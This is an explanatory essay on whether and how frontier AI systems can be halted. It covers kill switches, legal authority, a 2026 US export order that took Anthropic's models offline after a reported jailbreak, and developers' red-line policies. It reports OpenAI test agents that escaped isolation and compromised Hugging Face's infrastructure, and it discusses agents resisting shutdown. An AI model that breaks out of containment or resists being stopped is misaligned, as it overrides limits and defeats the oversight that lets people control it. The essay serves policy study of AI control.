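# Could a frontier AI developer be made to halt a dangerous system, and what would "military-grade intervention" require?

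## What does it mean to halt a frontier AI system?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Halting one of their systems means enforcing a stop, which can range from taking a model away from customers to ending its training or shutting down every running copy. Who could do this, and how, became a practical question for governments in 2026. People often confuse two problems within that question: a company might refuse to stop a system it can switch off, or it might be willing to stop a system but no longer able to.

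Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now heads Microsoft's AI division, was describing the runaway system when he listed four abilities: improving itself by modifying its own code, setting its own goals, acting autonomously and gathering its own resources. He said that in 5 to 10 years, stopping a system with all four would take "military-grade intervention".

It is hard to say when those years begin, because Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI chief warns future systems may need "military-grade intervention"* took the remark from an Instagram clip and named neither the interview nor its date. Suleyman has made similar remarks since at least 2023. Asked about the coming decade in Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), he picked out an AI that rewrites its own code, "taking a human out of the loop". In a podcast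 transcribed as The Singju Post's *The Next 10 Years Will Change Humanity Forever* (2025), he gave nearly the same list without the resources, thought such a system would be "very hard to contain", and said Microsoft was not trying to build it. His window runs from 2028 to 2033 if the clip dates from 2023, or from 2030 to 2035 if it dates from 2025.

Each of the four abilities makes the system harder to stop. If it improves itself, the version now running may differ from the one that was tested. If it sets its own goals, people can no longer predict what it will do next from the task they gave it. If it acts autonomously, nobody has to approve each step, so nobody can stop it by withholding approval. With money, accounts and rented computing power, it could keep running on machines other than its developer's. Such resources probably matter most for a halt, since a system that runs only in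 one company's building still depends on that building's electricity. The remark, as Windows Central quotes it, doesn't specify what the military would do.

Suleyman has also promised that Microsoft would stop well before that point. In Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025), he ruled out continuing with any system that had "the potential to run away from us", and called this a novel position in the industry. A year later he told the news site Axios that companies should not build systems they cannot align, meaning reliably get to act as people intend, according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). These statements concern a decision a company makes while it is still in control, whereas the military remark concerns the options left if nobody made that decision in time.

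### What there is to switch off

An AI model starts as a program full of adjustable numbers. In training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, code and other data through it, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers by small amounts to bring the output closer to what the developer wants. For a frontier model, this takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. The chips sit in data centres, large buildings that need a lot of power and cooling and often belong to a different company than the developer. People in the field call the chips and the processing they do "compute".

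Training a frontier model is expensive, but it produces a file of numbers, called the weights, that is easy to copy. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training, so a halt that covers only the original file may not stop the model from running elsewhere.

Most customers never have a copy of the model's weights. They send requests over the internet to a data centre, where the model runs and returns answers. Programmers connect their own software to the model in the same way, through an interface called an API. This gives the developer considerable control, because it can close one account or all of them. The developer of an open-weight model lacks this control because it has published the weights for anyone to download.

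AI agents are harder to halt than chatbots that only answer questions, which stop having much effect soon after people stop using them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt machinery that is already running, defines an agentic system as one that is technically able to plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. It has direct access to tools such as a web browser, a file system or the means to run code, so it can take actions that a chatbot would only describe. Some agents wait for a person to approve each step, while others run continuously and a human can at most override them.

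Developers also run models internally, often well before release, to test them, write software and help with research on the next model. This internal use can be dangerous on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate and got out to the open internet. According to Perez, about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. A ban on selling the models would not have prevented this, because no customer was involved.

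### How far a halt can reach

The mildest halt is to refuse or delay a release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 model under protest at the US government's request. Such a delay keeps the model from the public, but the company still has the weights, its employees can use them, and it can continue training the successor.

Withdrawing a model that customers already use goes a little further and is more disruptive, because businesses may have built their work around it. Anthropic withdrew two of its models in June 2026, when a government order barred foreign nationals from using them and the company had no way to sort its users by nationality. A company can reverse a withdrawal quickly because the model's weights remain intact. Withdrawal does not undo what customers' agents have already done, such as sending messages or installing software on someone else's machine.

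An order to end internal use has to cover both the developer's staff and the automated processes they have left running. Outsiders would find this much harder to check than a withdrawal from customers, who would notice at once. The model file remains in storage afterwards, and unless the order also covers training, the developer may still be training a new model.

Stopping training prevents, or at least postpones, the creation of a more capable model, but it doesn't affect models that already exist. Developers save the weights at intervals during a run, so a run that stops halfway usually leaves a working model, though a weaker one than planned. Training and internal use can be stopped separately, so their order here is loose. A company could stop all training and keep using its best model for everything else, or do the reverse.

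The next step is to secure the file containing the weights by locking it away from thieves and staff, moving it to machines with no network connection, or deleting it. Even after deletion, the developer still has enough data, code, chips and experienced people to train a similar system. Deletion also doesn't affect copies that have already left the developer's control.

The widest halt therefore includes searching for copies in backups, at cloud providers, in the hands of thieves or foreign intelligence services, and on servers where an agent has installed itself. Any copy the search misses can still run, and the searchers have no obvious way to prove they found them all. For an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, this kind of halt is close to hopeless.

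The popular phrase "kill switch" covers most of these measures and blurs the differences between them. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from a Georgetown University research centre, traces the idea to industrial safety, where automatic systems halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. For AI, it places possible switches at many levels, from chips and the power supply to software and communications networks. Whoever has technical control of a level has to operate its switch, and that may well not be the developer. Switches at each level can also be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one internet address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or all of them, though disconnecting them all is far more disruptive to its other users.

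The right kind of halt depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that if a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking his IP address or restricting his API access may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require using several broad off switches at once, and their owners would have to coordinate. Somebody must first identify the source of the incident, and afterwards check that the intervention worked.

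### What a stop needs besides a switch

Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, thinks the talk of switches misdescribes the problem. A switch is a device, and stopping something is a practice with rules. He names four things that any such practice must settle. There has to be a technical means of stopping the system. Somebody has to hold the authority to use it, if necessary over another's objection. There has to be a trigger, the evidence or event that justifies acting. And there has to be a rule on whose knowledge counts when people start a stop, confirm that it was right or contest it, since a developer's engineers, a government institute and an ordinary user may all see different things. (His own terms are technical affordances, interruption authority, epistemic triggers and epistemic standing.)

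His simplest example is the red button beside an escalator. The button works, anyone may press it, the danger is visible, and recognising it takes no expertise. But on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. A stop can therefore fail because nobody acts, even when all four elements are in place. It can also fail when someone presses the button for no reason and the jolt injures people.

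Elements that can be taken for granted with an escalator are in dispute with a frontier model. In June 2026 Anthropic plainly had the technical means to cut off access. In Perez's reading, the company and the government disagreed about everything else: who should hold the authority, what evidence was enough, and who should have the last word on the model's safety.

Perez also examined what is missing when nobody stops a harmful system. He had two language models from rival laboratories classify some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 per cent of them, no stop occurred. In cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, someone usually had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear legal authority to use it. In cases involving vehicles, robots and agents, the technical capacity to intervene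 was usually missing. These findings rest on a language model's judgement of what could have happened, and driverless cars are an imperfect guide to frontier models. Still, the results suggest that a law granting the power to halt would help least with systems that act on their own.

### Who, or what, is resisting

Four cases need keeping apart, because a different requirement gives way in each.

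In the easiest case, the developer obeys the order, the model has no means of continuing to run, and the shutdown is routine. The June withdrawal was such a case. Deciding whether to order a halt is still difficult, because a mistaken one can deprive a very large number of people of a service for no benefit.

A company may instead refuse to halt a system it still controls. The dispute is then between people, and the law has long dealt with people who defy it. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests, and American courts sent two of those involved to prison. Perez points out that people, not the cars, were behind the scheme. A government facing a defiant AI developer would likewise be dealing with executives, staff, buildings and power lines. It would need legal authority, people able to enforce it, and enough technical knowledge to find the right machines without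 the company's help.

When the developer cooperates but the system resists or has copies elsewhere, an order to the developer achieves little, because the developer already wants what the government wants. Perez sees this possibility of resistance as the difference between AI and earlier machinery. A train resists stopping only through its momentum, while a sufficiently capable agent could model the mechanisms meant to halt it and act to defeat them. The July break-in was a partial example. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. Until then, Hugging Face could not reach the agents behind the attack, and OpenAI, which could, had not yet identified them as its own.

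Suleyman's "military-grade" remark belongs to this case. He later suggested another way a system might come to resist, telling CNBC in September 2026 that an AI that thinks it has rights would be much harder to turn off, interrupt or control, as reported in Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI's 'Hugging Face' incident*. AI companies are already building emergency brakes, but according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers do not yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them.

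Finally, a foreign state may protect the developer. The system may be working as its owners intend, and the only people who want it stopped may be in other countries, whose courts and regulators have no power over it. Their governments can negotiate, withhold chips and other supplies, covertly sabotage the project or attack its data centres, but sabotage and attacks risk retaliation from the state protecting the developer.

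An incident can move from one case to another. A company that contests an order for a month may lose control in that time of a system it could have switched off on the first day. If a thief takes the weights to another country, a problem between a government and a company becomes one between governments.

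## Has a government already forced a developer to switch off a model?

The US government forced Anthropic to switch off its two newest models on 12 June 2026. The Commerce Department, which runs most American export controls, sent the company a letter that afternoon, and Anthropic withdrew the models from every customer in the world in under five hours. The National Law Review called this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The models stayed offline for almost three weeks. No court ruled on the order, and the government and Anthropic disagree about much of what led up to it.

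### The release and the warning

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which the company says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. It released Fable 5 to the general public with much stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), these included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

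On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to say that someone could jailbreak the new models (get past their safeguards with unusual prompts), as Amazon's researchers had done. The call puzzled people because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

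The government knew the release was coming. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told officials the release date several times and that they had not objected. Anthropic claims it had explicit approval. An administration official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) complained that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. These claims are compatible, since Anthropic had said publicly at the launch that no developer could make a model fully jailbreak-proof.

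Relations were already poor. A couple of weeks earlier, the White House had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to a Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had cut off its access without needing a threat.

### The day of the order

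Officials say they spent hours early on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* reports that a company spokesperson also told Politico about a deadline. Both accounts of the deadline therefore come from people at Anthropic. If the deadline was real, the models were still running when it passed.

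Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting on President Trump's instructions, then called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say a letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21pm, and a US official later confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign national without US permanent residence, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The letter cited national security but, according to the company, gave no specifics.

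Under the order, Americans could still use both models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Even a passport check at login would have missed some foreign users, because many businesses connect their own software to the model. The National Law Review pointed out that a foreign employee might reach it through a sales platform or an automated agent without ever dealing with Anthropic directly. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone, and Fable's users had lost access by about 10pm. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

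Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that the worldwide shutdown was deliberate, not an accident of bad drafting. Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal. If this account is right, the government wanted a halt and used a rule about foreigners because export law was the tool it had.

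### What each side said about the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix it or pull the model. He described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. Nolan (2026), a Fortune reporter, adds that officials reportedly also worried about unauthorised Chinese access. A US official said the government had run its own tests, but the government has published no specific findings.

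Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying it had reviewed a demonstration and found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. It said other publicly available models could also find them without anyone bypassing a safeguard. Anthropic later found that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same.

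Some outsiders backed Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and thought the government's response was well out of proportion. Other cybersecurity experts wrote an open letter to the administration saying that competing models had the same weakness. But Anthropic had shown Moussouris the findings, and it ran the comparison tests on its own product. Six weeks after the order, Rasser wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that it was still unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims.

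The two sides also differed partly in how they judged the danger. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced. By that standard, taking Fable offline kept nothing from an attacker if a weaker model would write the same code for anyone who asked. Officials seem to have been more concerned about the abilities that Fable's safeguards were meant to block. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none passed the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 could match the particular result, because a way round Fable's safeguards might also give access to abilities that GPT-5.5 doesn't have.

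Anthropic answers this worry by distinguishing narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a single behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, despite thousands of hours of attempts by the company, the American and British governments and private testers. Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak unlocked only the probably harmless requests that the classifiers blocked as a precaution. This is a good argument about Amazon's jailbreak, and the public evidence favours Anthropic, but it offers less assurance about future jailbreaks because the company itself thinks someone will probably find a universal one eventually.

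Technical evidence may not have been the only reason for the order. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously and moved to fix it or pause access. Another said that a settlement might come down to an "attitude fix". Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. A federal judge struck down that label in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that an appeals panel has let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's models and that the company wants that decision reconsidered. A White House official called the two disputes completely unrelated, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon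 had been right to throw the company out.

### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where one of its founders, Tom Brown, went through how the model behaved under stress with government specialists. According to a US official, the company hoped to show that it had already solved the problem. But the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, told the company that its changes were not good enough, and it made more.

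The main fix was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked request to an older model. It also interrupts harmless programming work more often than before. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. This seems to conflict with the official's account of CAISI rejecting the first changes, although both could be true if a safeguard can be very strong in general and still fail the government's test on one point. CAISI's own findings might settle the question, but Anthropic and an unnamed official are the only sources for what the agency thought.

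On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and users around the world regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

In the same announcement, Anthropic made promises to the government besides the classifier. It would give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its own technical staff to help them test. It would also notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, based on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many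 different attacks it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could discover it. Nobody had agreed on such a scale before June, so officials and the company had to work out what would count as a sufficient repair while the models were offline.

Perez sees merit in this staged return. He notes that existing rules for stopping AI systems almost entirely neglect how a stopped system may start again, whereas here the government restored access step by step as evidence came in. But it did this through negotiation, and another company could not look up the conditions in advance.

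### Was the order lawful?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The department normally makes new rules through a public process in which affected companies can comment. It can avoid that delay by privately telling one company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually to control sales to particular buyers in China. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

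Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The letter cited two provisions, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds difficulties with both. One covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order also applied to a Canadian programmer, and the letter did not specify any military-intelligence use of the models. The other provision allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It seems to fit the case better, but neither provision establishes that using a model counts as exporting it.

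The government's best-known way around this difficulty is the "deemed export". If an American engineer shows a controlled design to a foreign colleague in Texas, the law can treat this as an export to the colleague's home country, even though nothing has crossed a border. The rule covers any "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Designs and source code easily fit this rule because the colleague can learn the technology from them and reproduce it.

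Someone who uses a model hosted in a data centre receives its answers but not its weights, code or design. Under the department's 2016 guidance, potential access alone to a technology isn't a release, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations. The *Harvard Law Review* essay concludes that if using Fable isn't a release either, the department had no authority to cut off foreigners inside the United States. For users abroad, the letter relied on a ban on "sending or taking" the model out of the country. But Rasser, citing the same essay, notes that the software stays on American servers when a foreigner queries it.

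In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, takes this as a sign that the House did not think existing law covered such use.

The government could reply that access gradually gives the technology away. A rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation, and Anthropic itself has often accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can slowly reconstruct the source code from it. If sharing object code doesn't count as a release despite that possibility, it is hard to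 see why sharing a chatbot's answers should count as one because of distillation.

Rozenshtein considers another theory, under which the models' answers are themselves the controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use certain items, which might include tools for cyberattacks. On this reading, an answer that helped a foreigner build such a tool would be an export. Even then, the theory would support a ban on all use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop such answers, which depends on the same disputed facts as before. The letter didn't rely on this theory. It named the two models and didn't mention particular outputs.

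Export law applies most clearly to the weights, but controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees at Anthropic who work with them directly. Rozenshtein warns that these employees may include the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. The department's legal case was therefore strongest for restricting some of Anthropic's staff, although its practical aim was to cut off the public's access.

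Rozenshtein, writing on 15 June before the letter's text came out, thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, written with the letter available, called the legal backing novel and uncertain. The later judgement deserves more weight, partly because the military intelligence provision turned out to fit very badly.

The president also has wide powers over foreign transactions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the Treasury already uses to restrict some cloud services to Russia. However, the Berman Amendment protects the free exchange of ideas by barring the president from using the Act to block "informational materials". A model's answers might well qualify, though no court has decided the point. This exception would not directly defeat the June letter, which cited the export control law, but it would matter if the government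 relied on emergency powers to defend the order. Export law has a somewhat similar exception for widely disseminated software, which Anthropic could plausibly have invoked.

### The lawsuit that ended early

The first court challenge came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds software for litigators. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, so the order would have barred them from Fable 5 even if Anthropic had been able to keep its American users connected. Legion said it could never make up the ground it lost to competitors and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It also claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion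 LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

Legion argued that the order went beyond what the export control act and the emergency powers act allow, and it invoked the Berman Amendment. It also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency's use of a power of great economic or political importance. Rasser considers this the most consequential argument. The doctrine had been central in February, when the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that the administration had imposed under emergency powers. If the courts extended it to AI, old statutes would be a poor legal basis for ordering a halt in the future.

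Legion voluntarily dropped the case after the government lifted the order, as Sawicki reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said the question had been whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That question is still open. Anthropic had already chosen to cooperate, and on the day the lawsuit became public its spokesperson thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter.

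### OpenAI's delay without an order

OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6, which it accepted under protest, began while Anthropic's models were still offline. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements that began in 2024 and that CAISI later took over. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, because an executive order of 2 June had set out a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release and stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

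A source told Axios that in early July the company was in daily technical talks with officials about the release, but did not know what Anthropic and the White House had discussed. It released GPT-5.6 around 9 July, about two weeks after the delay became public.

Anthropic had also received a request before it received an order, and according to the government, it refused. OpenAI had seen that order by the time it got its own request, which probably made refusing less attractive, although OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to keep the government's goodwill. The day after the June order, an official had said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. One person familiar with the matter told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime" that would keep companies from crossing the White House. If so, the government had in practice gained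 much of the power over releases that its executive order disclaimed, at least as long as companies believed it would send another letter.

The OpenAI delay also disrupted the public much less. Nobody had built anything on GPT-5.6 yet, so no customer lost a tool in the middle of a project. Legion, by contrast, had discovered on a Saturday that the model central to its development was gone.

### How much of a precedent it is

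Anthropic would not take its models down when officials asked, or at least not quickly enough for them, but it took them down within hours of receiving the legal order in June. It complied even though it thought the government had the facts wrong and good lawyers could have challenged the order. This is strong evidence that Washington would switch off a leading company's best product.

The episode is weaker evidence about a developer determined to carry on. Anthropic regarded the order as a misunderstanding and expected to have its models back soon. It had also publicly argued that government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law set out a fair process. Waiting meant some lost revenue and embarrassment, while defiance would have meant a fight with a government whose support it needed. A company told to give up a model permanently, or to abandon a lead over its rivals, would probably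 go to court at once, and the legal doubts about the June letter suggest that it might win.

The order was also narrow. It made Anthropic withdraw the models from customers and forbade the company to send them abroad or let its foreign staff use them. It did not require Anthropic to delete or lock away the weights on its own machines, so American employees could lawfully go on running both models. Some presumably did, since the company and the government spent those weeks testing new safeguards. The letter did not restrict training either, so Anthropic was free to work on a more powerful successor throughout.

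Restricting access was a reasonable response to the government's fear that outsiders would use Fable 5 for cyberattacks, because outsiders could reach the model only through services that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. The same order would have done little about the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. It would have barred OpenAI's foreign employees from working with those models, but their American colleagues could still have run the test that led to the break-in.

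The events in June also did not test whether anyone could stop a system that resists. Fable 5 ran where Anthropic had deployed it, there were no reports of stolen copies, and the model did not try to stay online.

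## Do developers stop when they reach their own red lines?

The order of June 2026 came from a government, but frontier developers have also promised to restrain themselves. They publish frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and describe what they will do when one of their models acquires them. People often call these capability thresholds red lines, though few of them require development to stop. Usually the company promises not to pass the threshold without adequate safeguards, and decides for itself what is adequate.

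OpenAI stopped part of its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, first for two weeks and then for eleven days. Anthropic also paused some training. OpenAI acted mainly because its models had escaped from their test environments, and it resumed once it was satisfied with its own repairs. When one of its models reached the highest danger level in its framework, OpenAI released the model with extra safeguards.

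### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once made the firmest promise of any developer to stop at its own red lines. In September 2023 it published a policy for managing catastrophic risks, and later versions committed it not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that each level of capability had its own required protections, backed by a commitment to pause development.

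By early 2026 the thresholds were becoming hard to apply. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy and dropped the pledge to pause.

According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the reason was a collective action problem, in which each company's sensible choice produces a bad result for everyone. If one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

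The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that every developer of AI that can automate research show that not even a state-backed team could cause a catastrophe by misusing the model or stealing its weights. The company itself plans more modest steps, which are to research stronger security, log all critical development work, test the model's behaviour, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

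Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. Neither promise covers the most worrying case, in which a careless rival is close behind. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

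The threshold for a highly capable model is also high. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic takes dramatic acceleration to mean roughly two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of nine, a year at double the pace would give a factor of 81.

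Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. Under the July revision, steady or slowing overall progress doesn't meet the acceleration test, even if it is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and reasons that a steady trend may just continue. That is a fair argument, but under this test AI could be doing much of the work of building its successor before the promise to delay takes effect.

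Anthropic had changed another threshold earlier, in October 2024. It concerned a model's ability to replicate and adapt autonomously, which directly affects whether anyone could still switch the model off. Reaching that threshold had automatically required stricter safeguards, but after the change it led instead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic said the levels of ability it had first considered did not justify the stricter standard.

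Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's scaling policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether work goes ahead. If their case relies heavily on rivals' models posing similar dangers anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, so nobody needs a special power to waive it. The company only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

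The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he thought doing so openly was more honest than quietly breaking them later. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, as any company is. The old promise mattered because it limited Anthropic's freedom to continue.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

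On paper, OpenAI's promise is firmer than Anthropic's. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches "Critical", the safeguards must also be sufficient during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

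Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that, in cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems by itself or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. Safeguards during development make sense for such a model, since the July break-in involved no customers.

A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards to require. Management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

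OpenAI also has an exception for competition, which lets it "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). This exception is narrower than Anthropic's because it applies after a rival has released a dangerous system, while Anthropic's promise to wait can lapse when a rival is close to building one.

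The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was also conditional. A model that reached one of the framework's critical capability levels could go to general release only after a governance body inside the company approved a safety case, a structured argument that the model was safe enough. But the company warned that its adherence to the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protocols.

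### Models that are already running

These promises mostly concern whether to train or release the next model, and offer much less guidance on switching off one that people already use. Perez found a similar weakness in public rules. Of the forty AI governance instruments surveyed from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when to restart.

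Anthropic's policy has become less specific about stopping. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force until February, had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". The current version has no such section and no procedure for withdrawing a running model. OpenAI has pledged in general terms to slow or stop the "deployment of systems we find ourselves unable to sufficiently safeguard". That wording could cover a model already in use, but OpenAI decides when the pledge applies.

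OpenAI has a more definite rule for its own research. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when an AI agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. They must therefore justify continuing, which the company's broader promises generally don't require.

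OpenAI added a way to enforce such decisions in November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the company's Control Room system can cut off a research job's access to the model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. OpenAI has separate systems for taking down models that customers use. *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* (CIOL) reports that the company has not published independent test results for Control Room or said how often it has used it. So OpenAI says it can halt a running model, and it has a rule for halting suspicious research activity. A comparable public rule for withdrawing a commercial model would be harder to write, because millions of people might depend on the model.

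### What OpenAI stopped in the summer

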